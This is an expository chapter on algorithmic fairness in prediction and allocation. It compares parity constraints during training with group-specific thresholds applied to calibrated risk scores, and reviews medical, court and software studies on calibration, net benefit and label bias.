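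Equity irrelevance also implies that the planner should give the model group membership as a feature. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tested this on college admissions and found that including race can increase both equity and efficiency, because a feature may predict success better in one group than in another. A model given group membership can learn this difference and rank each group's applicants more accurately, so the admitted students do better at any given group mix. The college can use part of that gain to admit more students from the disadvantaged group and still have a stronger class than before.

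Rambachan and colleagues' result still holds when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. A planner who wants productive workers but has only performance reviews should predict the reviews as accurately as she can, then use her beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity to convert the predictions. She should ignore the data only if she believes that reviews contain no information about productivity. But this assumes that she has sound beliefs about the relationship, which institutions often lack. In a shorter article, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the same four researchers accept that the result depends on its assumptions and may not hold in every application.

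The most contestable assumption is that equity depends only on the results of selection. Someone might object to the estimates themselves, for instance because a model that uses race may encourage beliefs in inherent racial differences. The welfare function leaves out this concern, and changing a threshold will not address it.

### Seven hundred places

Suppose that the outcome in the running example is a preventable illness, and that a clinic has 700 places on a programme that prevents it. A place does good only if it goes to someone who would otherwise fall ill, so the clinic wants to reach as many of these cases as possible. The table compares its best selection without parity and its best selection with equal rates:

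| | Without parity | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Places in group A | 500 people with a 60% risk | 350 people with a 60% risk |
| Places in group B | 200 people with a 60% risk | 200 with a 60% risk and 150 with a 20% risk |
| Cases reached in A | 300 | 210 |
| Cases reached in B | 120 | 150 |
| Total cases reached | 420 | 360 |

To select both groups at the same rate, the clinic takes the 350 people with the highest risk in each. In A, the cut-off is 60%, and a lottery picks 350 of the 500 high-risk people. In B, the cut-off is 20%, and after the high-risk people are selected, a lottery fills the remaining 150 places from the 800 low-risk people.

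A clinic that used the independence-constrained scores with a single cut-off would select the same mix. It would give places to all 400 people who score 0.6 and fill the other 300 places by lot from the 600 people who score 0.4, who are split equally between the groups. On average, it would select 350 high-risk people in A, and 200 high-risk and 150 low-risk people in B.

Both clinics reach 360 cases, but only the clinic with accurate scores can tell how many more it would have reached without parity. It can see from its records that 150 people with a 60% risk missed out while 150 people with a 20% risk got places, a loss of 150 × 0.4 = 60 cases. In the other clinic's records, everyone at the margin has a score of 0.4, whether or not they got a place. The scores of its 700 participants add up to 360, and no other 700 people in its records have a higher total, so parity appears not to reduce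 the number of cases reached.

A clinic that knows this trade-off can also decide how many places to move from A to B. It reaches 0.4 fewer cases for each place it moves, so moving only 50 places would mean reaching 20 fewer cases. If it later decides that equal true positive rates matter more than equal selection rates, it can move about 145 places instead of 150 without retraining the model. It then reaches about 53% of the cases in each group, or 362 in all.

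The example also shows a limitation of Rambachan and colleagues' welfare function. Under that function, the clinic should give a place to a low-risk person in B instead of a high-risk person in A only if it values a case in B more than three times as much, since 0.6 is three times 0.2. Above that ratio, it should move every place, leaving group A with none. At exactly three, every mix between these extremes is equally good, including equal selection rates. The thresholds would shift more gradually if risks took many values, but a clinic that cares about the mix itself needs a different function. According to Rambachan and colleagues, the 2018 paper used one in which the share of places going to the disadvantaged group counts directly. The swapping argument applies to both functions.

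### The price of parity in screening and court appearances

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, calculated such trade-offs for two policies. For diabetes screening, they used national health survey data to estimate the risk of 18,000 American adults from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Following earlier medical research, they assumed that screening typically benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. If a clinic applied that threshold to everyone, it would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

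To screen 85% of each group, the clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then undergo tests whose expected burdens outweigh their expected benefits, and some Asian patients would miss tests worth having. Equalizing false negative rates has similar effects. At the common threshold, the clinic would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%.

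Tests are not scarce here, so no one else benefits when an Asian patient goes untested. The group thresholds are the best way to equalize screening rates, but they leave members of both groups worse off. With accurate scores, the clinic can see this harm and has a reason to abandon the goal of equal rates. If a constrained model had produced the same decisions, the clinic could not have seen the harm from its scores.

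The second policy involves real scarcity. People who miss a court date in the United States often face arrest, and many miss it for lack of transport. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for rides to court and 10,000 residents with upcoming dates, half of them black and half white. Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The city could choose among these policies:

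| Share of rides for black residents | Additional court appearances |
|---|---|
| 10% | 680 |
| 30% | 730 |
| 50% | 710 |
| 70% | 620 |
| 90% | 520 |

Equal shares result in 20 fewer appearances than the most efficient policy, and going from 50% to 70% results in another 90 fewer. When the researchers put these options to 144 Americans, the most popular choice was 50%, and only 19% preferred the policy with the most appearances. The respondents disagreed widely, but they knew how many appearances each option would produce. A city could make this choice only if it had accurate estimates of who would appear in court without a ride.

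### What calibration requires at the cut-offs

Decision-time adjustment needs scores that are accurate within each group near that group's cut-off, but they can be less accurate elsewhere. If a clinic screens people whose predicted risk is above 1.5%, it will test a patient whose true risk is 20% even if the model estimates 15%. Near the threshold, an error of half a percentage point can reverse the decision.

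Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a second model without race or ethnicity. When it estimated a risk of 1%, the actual rate was about 0.5% for white patients and 1.6% for Asian patients. At the 1.5% threshold, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one that they could expect to leave them worse off.

An institution that just wants to fill a fixed number of places in each group needs only the correct ranking within each group. Scores that are uniformly too high don't change who it selects. It does need accurate probabilities to calculate what it loses by fixing the number of places per group. In the 700-place example, the clinic can find the top 350 people in each group from ranks alone, but it can't calculate the 60 lost cases unless it knows that the marginal risks are 60% and 20%.

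Averages over the whole score range are a poor test of these requirements, because most people may be far from any cut-off. The institution should compare scores with outcomes just above and below each group's cut-off, which can be difficult in small groups. It also needs informative scores, since pooled scores can be calibrated at the cut-off and still lead to bad choices.

The decisions are not estimates of probability. In the clinic with equal selection rates, 60% of the participants from A would otherwise have fallen ill, compared with about 43% of those from B. Someone who assumed that being selected meant the same level of risk in both groups would be wrong, but could correct the mistake by checking the stored scores of 0.2 and 0.6.

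### A group-threshold rule in software

Fairlearn's *Threshold optimizer*, the documentation for a tool in an open-source software library, includes a rule of this kind. The example uses hospital records of patients with diabetes to predict whether they will be readmitted, with an ordinary logistic regression that has no fairness constraint. The tool then chooses separate thresholds for women and men so that the true positive rates match:

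| Predicted chance of readmission | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.110 | Flag | Flag |
| 0.104 to 0.110 | Flag with probability 0.371 | Flag |
| 0.099 to 0.104 | Flag with probability 0.371 | Flag with probability 0.002 |
| 0.096 to 0.099 | Flag with probability 0.371 | Do not flag |
| Below 0.096 | Do not flag | Do not flag |

The rule uses lotteries because two fixed thresholds rarely produce exactly equal rates. For a woman with a score of 0.10, the model estimates a 10% chance of readmission, and the tool has a 37.1% chance of flagging her. Fairlearn calls the second number the "probability to predict label 1", which a reader could easily mistake for her risk of readmission. It is only her chance of being flagged in the lottery, so an institution should never store it in place of the score.

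Equalized odds requires more randomness because the tool must match both error rates across groups. In Fairlearn's example with racial groups, the model predicts best for Asian patients, so the tool deliberately makes its decisions about them worse. For about 44.5% of Asian patients, chosen at random, it ignores the score and flags them with a probability of 0.511. An Asian patient with a score near zero therefore has about a 23% chance of being flagged, compared with about 4% for a white patient. Fairlearn warns that this harms the better-served group without helping anyone else, which philosophers call levelling down. However, users can see this adjustment in the printed rule.

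Other kinds of post-processing distort the scores as much as constrained training does. Suppose the clinic's software accepts only one cut-off. To select the people it wants, the clinic could change the scores of the 150 low-risk participants in B from 0.2 to 0.6, and those of the 150 high-risk people in A who missed out from 0.6 to 0.2. The stored scores would then predict 340 cases in each group instead of 400 in A and 280 in B. A hospital that used them for planning would make the same mistake as with the independence-constrained scores. Whether the clinic keeps the original estimates therefore matters more than when it makes the adjustment.

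### Separating prediction from allocation

Several philosophers and social scientists also want to judge predictions and decisions by different standards. Beigang points out that accuracy applies to predictions and expected utility to decisions, and that swapping them would be a category mistake. Moral standards differ in the same way, since a prediction can be biased, while a decision can distribute goods unjustly.

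Beigang illustrates the second problem with university admissions. A model predicts success from school grades, and the university admits everyone whose predicted chance of success exceeds 70%. This rule admits two of four applicants without dyslexia and one of four with it. The predictions pass Beigang's chosen test for bias, so if the university thinks that dyslexia should not affect anyone's chance of admission, better predictions will not help. It should instead consider a different threshold for dyslexic applicants. Beigang concludes that equal selection rates make sense only as a standard for allocation, because they do not depend on whether the predictions are true.

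This supports the case against imposing independence in training. The support does not extend to separation, because Beigang tests for bias with equalized odds. By that test, the accurate scores in the running example would count as biased, since people with the outcome have an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.37 in group B. Beigang leaves the choice of test open, however, and mentions calibration within groups as another option. When a model fails the test, Beigang proposes predicting more accurately for the group that suffers from the errors. In the running example, that would require new features, because the model already makes the best possible use of the one it has.

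Kuppler and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for the rule that allocates goods. They think moral debate belongs mostly to allocation, where an institution must choose among principles such as equality, desert, need and efficiency. For predictions, they propose "error fairness", which requires errors to be statistically independent of everything about the person, observed or not.

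Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because the errors depend on the features even when every score is exactly right. If the error is the score minus the outcome, people with a 20% risk and an accurate score have errors of 0.2 or −0.8, and people with a 60% risk have errors of 0.6 or −0.4. Kuppler and colleagues call their definition aspirational and suggest a less strict test, which is regressing the errors on the observed features and seeing how much the regression explains. The true risks pass because their average error is zero for every combination of features. The independence-constrained scores fail if group membership is among the features, since a score of 0.4 is too low in group A and too high in group B.

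Separating the two stages doesn't by itself determine what the goal of each should be. Kuppler and colleagues say that a researcher who rejects error fairness can apply another fairness definition to the predictions and keep the rest of their framework. Ruling out a parity constraint in training still requires the premise that the purpose of predictions is to estimate outcomes.

### Belief, action and hidden thresholds

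Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, draws a related distinction between what to believe about people and how to treat them, but her conclusion is less favourable to calibration. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we treat people, so she considers this measure ill-suited to fairness. She gives more weight to the balance between false positives and false negatives. In her view, a difference between groups in that balance is not itself unfair, but it is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

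Her position is still compatible with estimating first. Her preferred remedy is to make the algorithm more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to decide which other traits to rely on. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. Her remedy changes the model to improve its estimates, in line with equity irrelevance.

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) shows that belief and action are harder to separate when someone acts on a score. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with a score of 8 or more. A black defendant with a score of 8 has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice the chance of a white defendant with the same score. The effect is the same as if the judges had used accurate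 scores and set a lower threshold for black defendants, so miscalibration is equivalent to a hidden change of threshold.

The same reasoning applies to scores adjusted for fairness. With the penalty of λ = 0.1 on the gap in mean scores, and groups of equal size, a single cut-off of 0.6 on the adjusted scores corresponds to a true risk of 64.8% in A and 55.2% in B. An institution might have good reasons to set thresholds almost 10 points apart, but nobody chose these two or had to defend them, and a different λ would have produced different ones.

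Long accepts group-specific thresholds when mistakes do more harm in one group than in another. He thinks pretrial detention, for example, may do more harm to black defendants and their communities. But he rejects changing thresholds merely to equalize false positive rates, because those rates depend on base rates as well as on how seriously the institution takes each mistake. Estimating first lets both sides see the thresholds, which makes this disagreement easier to discuss but doesn't settle which equity goals are worth pursuing.

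In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that miscalibration is unfair in some uses but not in others. In their unfair case, Ann and Bob choose films using a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy each one. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0, so each should watch a film if the chance of enjoying it is above 50%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. If Bob's scores are always 20 percentage points too high, he will watch films that he has only a 30% chance of enjoying, and his average falls to 0.21. If the service treats all men this way, it discriminates against them. This case supports the premise that other people need the estimate, because Ann and Bob make their own decisions and the service can't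 protect them by setting a threshold.

In the case that Loi and Heitz consider fair, a judge decides on parole using a label of "high risk" or "low risk". The same label corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women, so it is not calibrated between the groups, but its error rates are equal for both. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Among people who would not reoffend, men and women then face the same expected harm, so the judge does not discriminate against either group.

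However, the label comes from applying different thresholds for men and women to scores that are calibrated within each group. The label is a decision, so this is decision-time adjustment. Loi and Heitz anticipate a similar objection and reply that the label, not the underlying score, affects the prisoners. That is true of the parole decision, but if the prison later used the label to decide who needs supervision, it would again need to know what "high risk" means for men and for women, and would have to go back to the original scores.

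Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook that includes *Classification*, goes further and questions whether fairness is a property of algorithms at all. If he is right, choosing between a training constraint and a threshold may distract an institution from more important questions. Rambachan and colleagues divide the gap between two groups' average predictions into differences in base rates, in how accurately the data record the outcome, and in the model's own errors. Changing the algorithm or its data can address only the last two. The running example has neither kind of error, so the entire 12-point gap comes from the base rates. The clinic's thresholds determine who gets the 700 places, but they don't address the reasons why 40% of one group and 28% of the other were going to fall ill.

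## What experiments show about constrained training and calibration

The case for estimating first depends on the assumption that a parity constraint makes scores worse as estimates. This is true when training succeeds completely, as in the examples so far, but a constraint could leave a real model's errors unchanged or even reduce them. Researchers can test this by comparing scores with outcome rates in each group, but in many fairness experiments they record only accuracy and parity.

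### Penalties on hospital models

Pfohl and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests that measured calibration. They used records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), an American insurance claims database (about 8.1 million) and a set of intensive care records (26,170). They used neural networks to predict outcomes such as death, a long stay or readmission within 30 days, and compared patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

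For each combination they trained an ordinary model and then added one of six penalties at each of the ten strengths, up to λ = 10. There were two penalties each for independence, separation and equal opportunity, one comparing the groups' whole score distributions and the other comparing only their average scores.

The ordinary model of readmission at Stanford started out well calibrated:

| Group | Patients | Readmission rate | AUC | Average overestimate |
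|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 points |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 points |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 points |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 points |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 points |

The model ranked black patients much less accurately than Asian patients, but its average score was within one percentage point of the outcome rate in every group. Liu and colleagues' theorem gives reason to expect such a close match from ordinary training. For black patients, though, the gap was still about an eighth of the readmission rate, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. The gap could also be due to chance, because the test set held a tenth of the patients, including about 780 black patients, and the observed rate in a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

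As λ rose, penalties aimed at separation or equal opportunity nearly always made the models predict less well for every group, and generally moved their scores further from the outcome rates. Penalties aimed at independence barely changed calibration when the groups were women and men, but did about as much damage as the other penalties when the groups were defined by age.

The penalties could also change what a score meant in one group relative to another, and where this effect was large, it was concentrated in a few groups. Models that predicted death in hospital, with patients grouped by age, were among the worst cases, possibly because death rates differed so much by age. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. If the average score in both groups were the overall rate of 2.1%, the model would estimate the younger patients' risk at more than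 three times its actual level and the older patients' risk at about half.

Aiming at separation did more harm than aiming at independence. This is harder to explain because, in theory, separation requires a smaller difference between the groups' average errors, as the equation in the section on the conflict showed. Some of the damage therefore probably came from the method. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with a hard limit on unfairness. They also applied the penalties to the logarithms of the scores, and on that scale 0.1% and 1% are as far apart as 10% and 100%.

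In a few cases, penalties had the opposite effect. With λ = 10, a penalty meant to give readmitted women and men the same distribution of scores widened the gap slightly, from 0.0056 to 0.0069. This gap is the average distance each sex's scores would have to move to match those of all readmitted patients, summed over the two sexes. An independence penalty of λ = 3.6 raised the AUC for black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. A penalty can help a badly fitted model, but this gain is weak evidence because the test set contained only about 45 readmitted black patients.

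Meeting a constraint could be just as misleading. When the groups were defined by age, an equal opportunity penalty of λ = 10 cut the violation of independence from 0.041 to 0.0010, but the AUC fell sharply in every age group. A model that gives everyone nearly the same score will satisfy any parity constraint, but its scores are of little use for predicting who will be readmitted.

### What distorted scores cost in decisions

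How much a scoring error matters depends on the threshold, so medical statisticians often evaluate a model by its net benefit at a threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − [t/(1 − t)] · FP/N.

N is the number of people, TP the number of flagged people who have the outcome, and FP the number of flagged people who don't. The threshold determines how much a false positive counts. A doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each case caught, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a case caught.

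In the running example, the independence-constrained scores lose net benefit at some thresholds and not at others:

| Threshold | Accurate scores | Independence-constrained scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.040 |

Miscalibration reduces net benefit only when it moves people across the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, both sets of scores flag everyone, so there is no loss. The losses at 0.3 and 0.5 come from the low-risk people flagged in B and the high-risk people missed in A.

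Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, applied net benefit to groups. The usual formula gives a group zero if none of its members are treated, however ill they are, so the researchers added the share of each group that would stay healthy without treatment. They also weighted the model's contribution by how well the treatment works.

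They then predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and simulated sending everyone with a predicted five-year risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme. A model that used ethnicity produced a gain for Asian patients equivalent to preventing diabetes in 55 of every 10,000 people. For white patients, whose base rate was much lower, the gain was 7 per 10,000. Leaving out ethnicity, which many people would regard as a fairness measure, made the model underestimate the risk of Asian and black patients. It also reduced the gain for Asian patients by more than half, or 32 per 10,000 (95% interval 16 to 49).

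Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also simulated a policy that picked 5% of people at random for the programme. It narrowed the gap between white and Asian patients by 25 units, but only by making both groups worse off.

Adjusting the decision gave better results in their second example, scans for lung cancer. They assumed there were enough scans for only 3% of the population and looked for thresholds that no alternative could beat on both total benefit and benefit to the worst-off group. Among these thresholds, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by up to 4.2 units per 10,000 people, while the total varied by at most 0.8. A health service could therefore favour the most deprived patients with little loss of total benefit and without changing anyone's estimated risk.

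Neither example involved a parity penalty, but a 2022 study of cardiovascular risk models by Pfohl and co-authors did. It found that adding fairness terms to training typically gave no patient group more net benefit than ordinary training with a well-chosen threshold. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 74 papers that measured an additional requirement such as fairness or robustness, and found a concrete recommendation for using such a measure during development in only one, the 2022 study.

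If net benefit is what matters, it might seem better to train for it directly. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, tried this. Net benefit changes only when someone crosses the threshold, which gives a training algorithm little guidance, so they replaced the sudden jump with a smooth slope. They started from models trained with log loss and continued training them on the new objective. The next table gives the average results over 59 combinations of dataset and threshold, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

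| Type of model | Trained with log loss | Then trained for net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| Boosted trees | 0.675 | 0.672 to 0.674 |

Only logistic regression improved, and the 95% interval for its gain just included zero. Logistic regression is rigid, so training it for decisions at the threshold can help when it can't fit the risks everywhere. Consistent with this, it gained most on the datasets where flexible boosted trees had the largest advantage over it. But switching to boosted trees and keeping the log loss raised net benefit about eleven times as much. The experiment had no fairness constraint, but it supports the idea behind estimating first, because training for one threshold instead of estimating risks usually didn't improve decisions even at that threshold.

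### Comparisons that leave calibration out

Computer scientists have often compared constrained training with adjusting a finished model's decisions, usually by measuring which method makes more correct decisions at a given level of parity. In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) start from ordinary probability estimates and work out which decisions to reverse. For each person, they divide the effect of a reversal on the parity gap by the resulting loss in accuracy. Reversing the decision for someone with a 60% risk lowers the chance that the decision is correct from 60% to 40%, a loss of 20 percentage points. For someone with a 20% risk, the chance falls from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 points.

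This is why, in the running example, the most accurate rule with equal flagging rates flags fewer people in A instead of more people in B. When the group is known, the method is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each group. When it isn't, a second model estimates each person's group from the features. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on census records, COMPAS and photographs of celebrities, their method matched or beat the constrained methods they tested.

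Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, are less favourable to adjustment. They argue that it often loses a lot of accuracy, whereas constrained training achieves a better trade-off but has to start again whenever the institution changes its fairness target. Their own method reshapes the features during training so that people cluster near the boundary of the strictest fair rule, and leaves the thresholds for later. It performed about as well as constrained training, and sometimes better. (When adjustment is suboptimal in theory is a matter for a later section.)

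Both papers evaluate methods by accuracy and parity, which do not show whether the scores still match outcome rates. This omission matters most for the second method, because it shapes the features to make later adjustments easy as well as to predict the outcome.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, carried out a clinical comparison with the same omission. They used 366,825 records of American outpatients receiving medication for opioid addiction and predicted who would leave treatment early. They then tried three remedies: reweighting the training data, the reductions approach to constrained training, and group-specific thresholds. The table gives the gap in false positive rates between black and white patients, in percentage points:

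| Type of model | No remedy | Reweighting | Constrained training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

The original gaps are far larger than the 7-point difference in base rates (60% of black patients and 53% of white patients left early). The models predicted poorly, with AUCs below 0.7, so many scores were probably close to the threshold, where a modest difference in risk can put many more people from one group on the wrong side.

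Group thresholds narrowed the gap most, except with the neural network. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the network's scores were mostly near 0 or 1, which left little room for adjustment. All three remedies often narrowed gaps by increasing errors for one group, and sometimes for both.

A clinic that wanted to tell patients their chance of staying in treatment would need to know what each remedy does to the scores. Group thresholds leave them unchanged, and the reductions approach replaces them with votes. Reweighting is easy to mistake for a harmless change to the data. It multiplies the weight of each combination of group and outcome by

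P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

which makes the weighted base rates equal. The model then estimates risk in an imaginary population where both groups have the outcome equally often. In the running example, a perfectly trained model that knows the group would report a 60% risk as about 54% in A and 67% in B, and a 20% risk as about 16% in A and 25% in B. These scores are close to those produced by the penalty that equalized the groups' average scores, although nobody has changed the training objective.

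Such side effects can easily go unnoticed. Of the 74 papers that Roth and colleagues surveyed, 62 tried to improve the additional measure, but only 48 checked what this did to any other measure.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, measured calibration for almost 400 variations of more than twenty methods on ten datasets. They recorded the calibration error of the worst-off group, but they were looking for methods that improve calibration, so their results show little about how much enforcing independence or separation harms it. They found it difficult to make scores mean the same thing across groups without group data. Methods that used this data only in training, to protect the group with the worst results, helped considerably. Ordinary boosted trees often had better calibration and predictive performance than neural networks with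 fairness interventions, so choosing a better model sometimes helped more than intervening.

### Miscalibration without any constraint

Recent medical studies show that a model can be badly calibrated even without a fairness constraint. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines the model that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in photographs. On 10,982 images, the model's AUC was 0.949 and did not differ significantly between women and men of similar age.

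The calibration test used additional models, trained to predict where the winner's scores would be wrong and checked on images held out from that training. It rejected the hypothesis that the scores were calibrated, and found much stronger evidence that they overestimated risk than that they underestimated it. Apart from the score itself, age was the feature most closely linked to the errors.

This shows that similar AUCs do not guarantee calibrated scores, but it doesn't show how large the errors were. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with that many images the test could reject a model for very small errors. They also tested two of the eighteen neural networks that make up the winning model. Age was a leading factor in overestimation for the network that did not receive patient details, but not for the one that did. This fits the earlier argument for including group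 membership in a model's inputs, though two networks are too few to confirm it.

Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, found a much larger distortion. They used almost 9 million hospital admissions in Ontario to predict which older patients would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. This happened in 8.9% of admissions, so they trained on a balanced sample in which the outcome was more common, a routine step that probably caused the distortion. Their boosted trees had an AUC of 0.82 but a binned calibration error of 0.323.

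If half of the training sample had the outcome, balancing would explain nearly all of this error. A drop in the outcome rate from 50% to 8.9% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, which is close to the calibration regression's intercept of −2.26. A modeller who balances the data this way is no longer doing unconstrained estimation, even without a fairness goal.

Ghazalbash and colleagues then used Platt scaling to correct all the scores with one curve. The binned error fell to 0.138, but the relative difference between groups grew. Suppose scores are 32 points too high in one group and 30 in another. A shared correction of 28 points leaves errors of 4 and 2. Both errors are much smaller, but one is now twice the other. The Ontario study measured fairness by such a ratio, so its result doesn't show that the correction made calibration worse for any group.

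Recalibrating all groups together can make one group's scores less accurate. Suppose that everyone in two equally large groups has a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs for 50% of one group and 30% of the other. The overall rate is 40%, so a shared correction changes everyone's score to 0.4. The first group's score was correct before and is now 10 percentage points too low. If a model's scores are already calibrated overall, as the best scores under independence are, a shared correction doesn't help either group.

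Fitting separate recalibration curves for different groups helped in Ontario, but not equally for every grouping. With one curve for patients from areas with very unstable housing and another for everyone else, the ratio of women's to men's calibration error was 0.975, close to the ideal of 1. The ratios for rural patients and for patients from unstable areas remained between 1.21 and 1.36. Curves fitted by sex almost equalized the errors of women and men but worked less well for housing. An institution that recalibrates by one attribute therefore has to check calibration for the others too.

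The size of the remaining error is uncertain because the measures give conflicting results. After correction, the logistic regression model had an almost perfect calibration slope (1.01) and intercept (0.01), but its binned error was 0.144. An average error of 14 percentage points would be surprising for an outcome that occurs 9% of the time.

### How large the distortion has to be

No single figure for the damage done by constrained training would apply everywhere, because it depends on the constraint, the method and the population. But under full independence, as shown earlier, at least one group's average score is off by half the base-rate gap or more:

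| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission at Stanford | Women and men | 4.5% and 5.7% | 0.6 points |
| Delayed discharge in Ontario | Men and women | 7.6% and 10.3% | 1.4 points |
| Death in hospital at Stanford | Ages 30–44 and 75–89 | 0.6% and 4.0% | 1.7 points |
| Leaving opioid treatment early | White and black patients | 53% and 60% | 3.6 points |

The first of these is no larger than the errors the ordinary readmission model already made for some groups. This helps explain why some penalties hardly affected calibration. The third is small in absolute terms but large compared with the younger patients' risk. Individual scores can be much further off than the averages, as they were for the people with a score of 0.4 in the running example.

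Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have large databases and routinely check calibration. The same penalties might do more or less damage in lending or hiring, where base rates and features differ. All the medical studies applied models to past records, and none observed doctors using constrained scores. Their estimates of net benefit therefore assume that doctors would follow the threshold and that treatments would work as well as they did in earlier trials.

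These experiments measure calibration error against recorded outcomes, which can differ from what actually happened. A patient who leaves a Stanford hospital and is readmitted elsewhere may be recorded as not readmitted, and a discharge counts as delayed only if staff marked it as delayed. If the records miss more cases in one group than in another, the model best calibrated to them will reproduce that error, and a fairness constraint that appears to worsen calibration could be moving the predictions closer to the true probabilities.

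## When the recorded outcome is biased

A parity constraint may bring scores closer to the truth if the records are biased. Arrest records, for example, are biased when police arrest members of one group more readily than members of another for the same conduct. People who use this argument to answer the charge that parity constraints distort scores agree that a score should estimate an outcome, but they argue that the recorded outcome is the wrong one to estimate.

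Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome people care about, and differs more in one group than in another. Although Corbett-Davies and Goel oppose parity constraints, they regard label bias as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

### Three sources of a gap

As Rambachan and colleagues pointed out, the gap between two groups' average predictions has three parts:

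gap in predictions = gap in true base rates + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error.

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. Estimation error is the difference between a group's average prediction and its recorded rate. Better training can reduce only the estimation error.

In the running example, the average scores are 0.40 in group A and 0.28 in group B, and until now the whole gap of 0.12 has come from a real difference in base rates. Suppose instead that the true rate is 28% in both groups, and that 120 of the 400 cases recorded in A are false. The records are unchanged, so a perfectly trained model produces the same scores, which still pass every calibration test against those records. But the gap is now entirely measurement error, and nobody could discover this from the records alone.

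The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of this problem. As the bias in the labels increased, the predictions for the affected group stayed calibrated to the biased label but became less calibrated to the true label.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that affects millions of patients. Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs, and health systems used the result as a measure of need. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and health.

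The scores were roughly calibrated by race as estimates of cost. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

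To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Requiring independence would have made this problem worse. Black patients already had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), so equalizing the score distributions would have lowered their scores relative to those of white patients. Equal selection rates would have cut their share of the programme from 17.7% to 11.9%, their share of the sample, even though they had an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients. The cost records already understated this difference in need, and independence would have removed it from the scores.

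### Outcomes recorded for only some people

Sometimes the record is accurate but exists only for people who received a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

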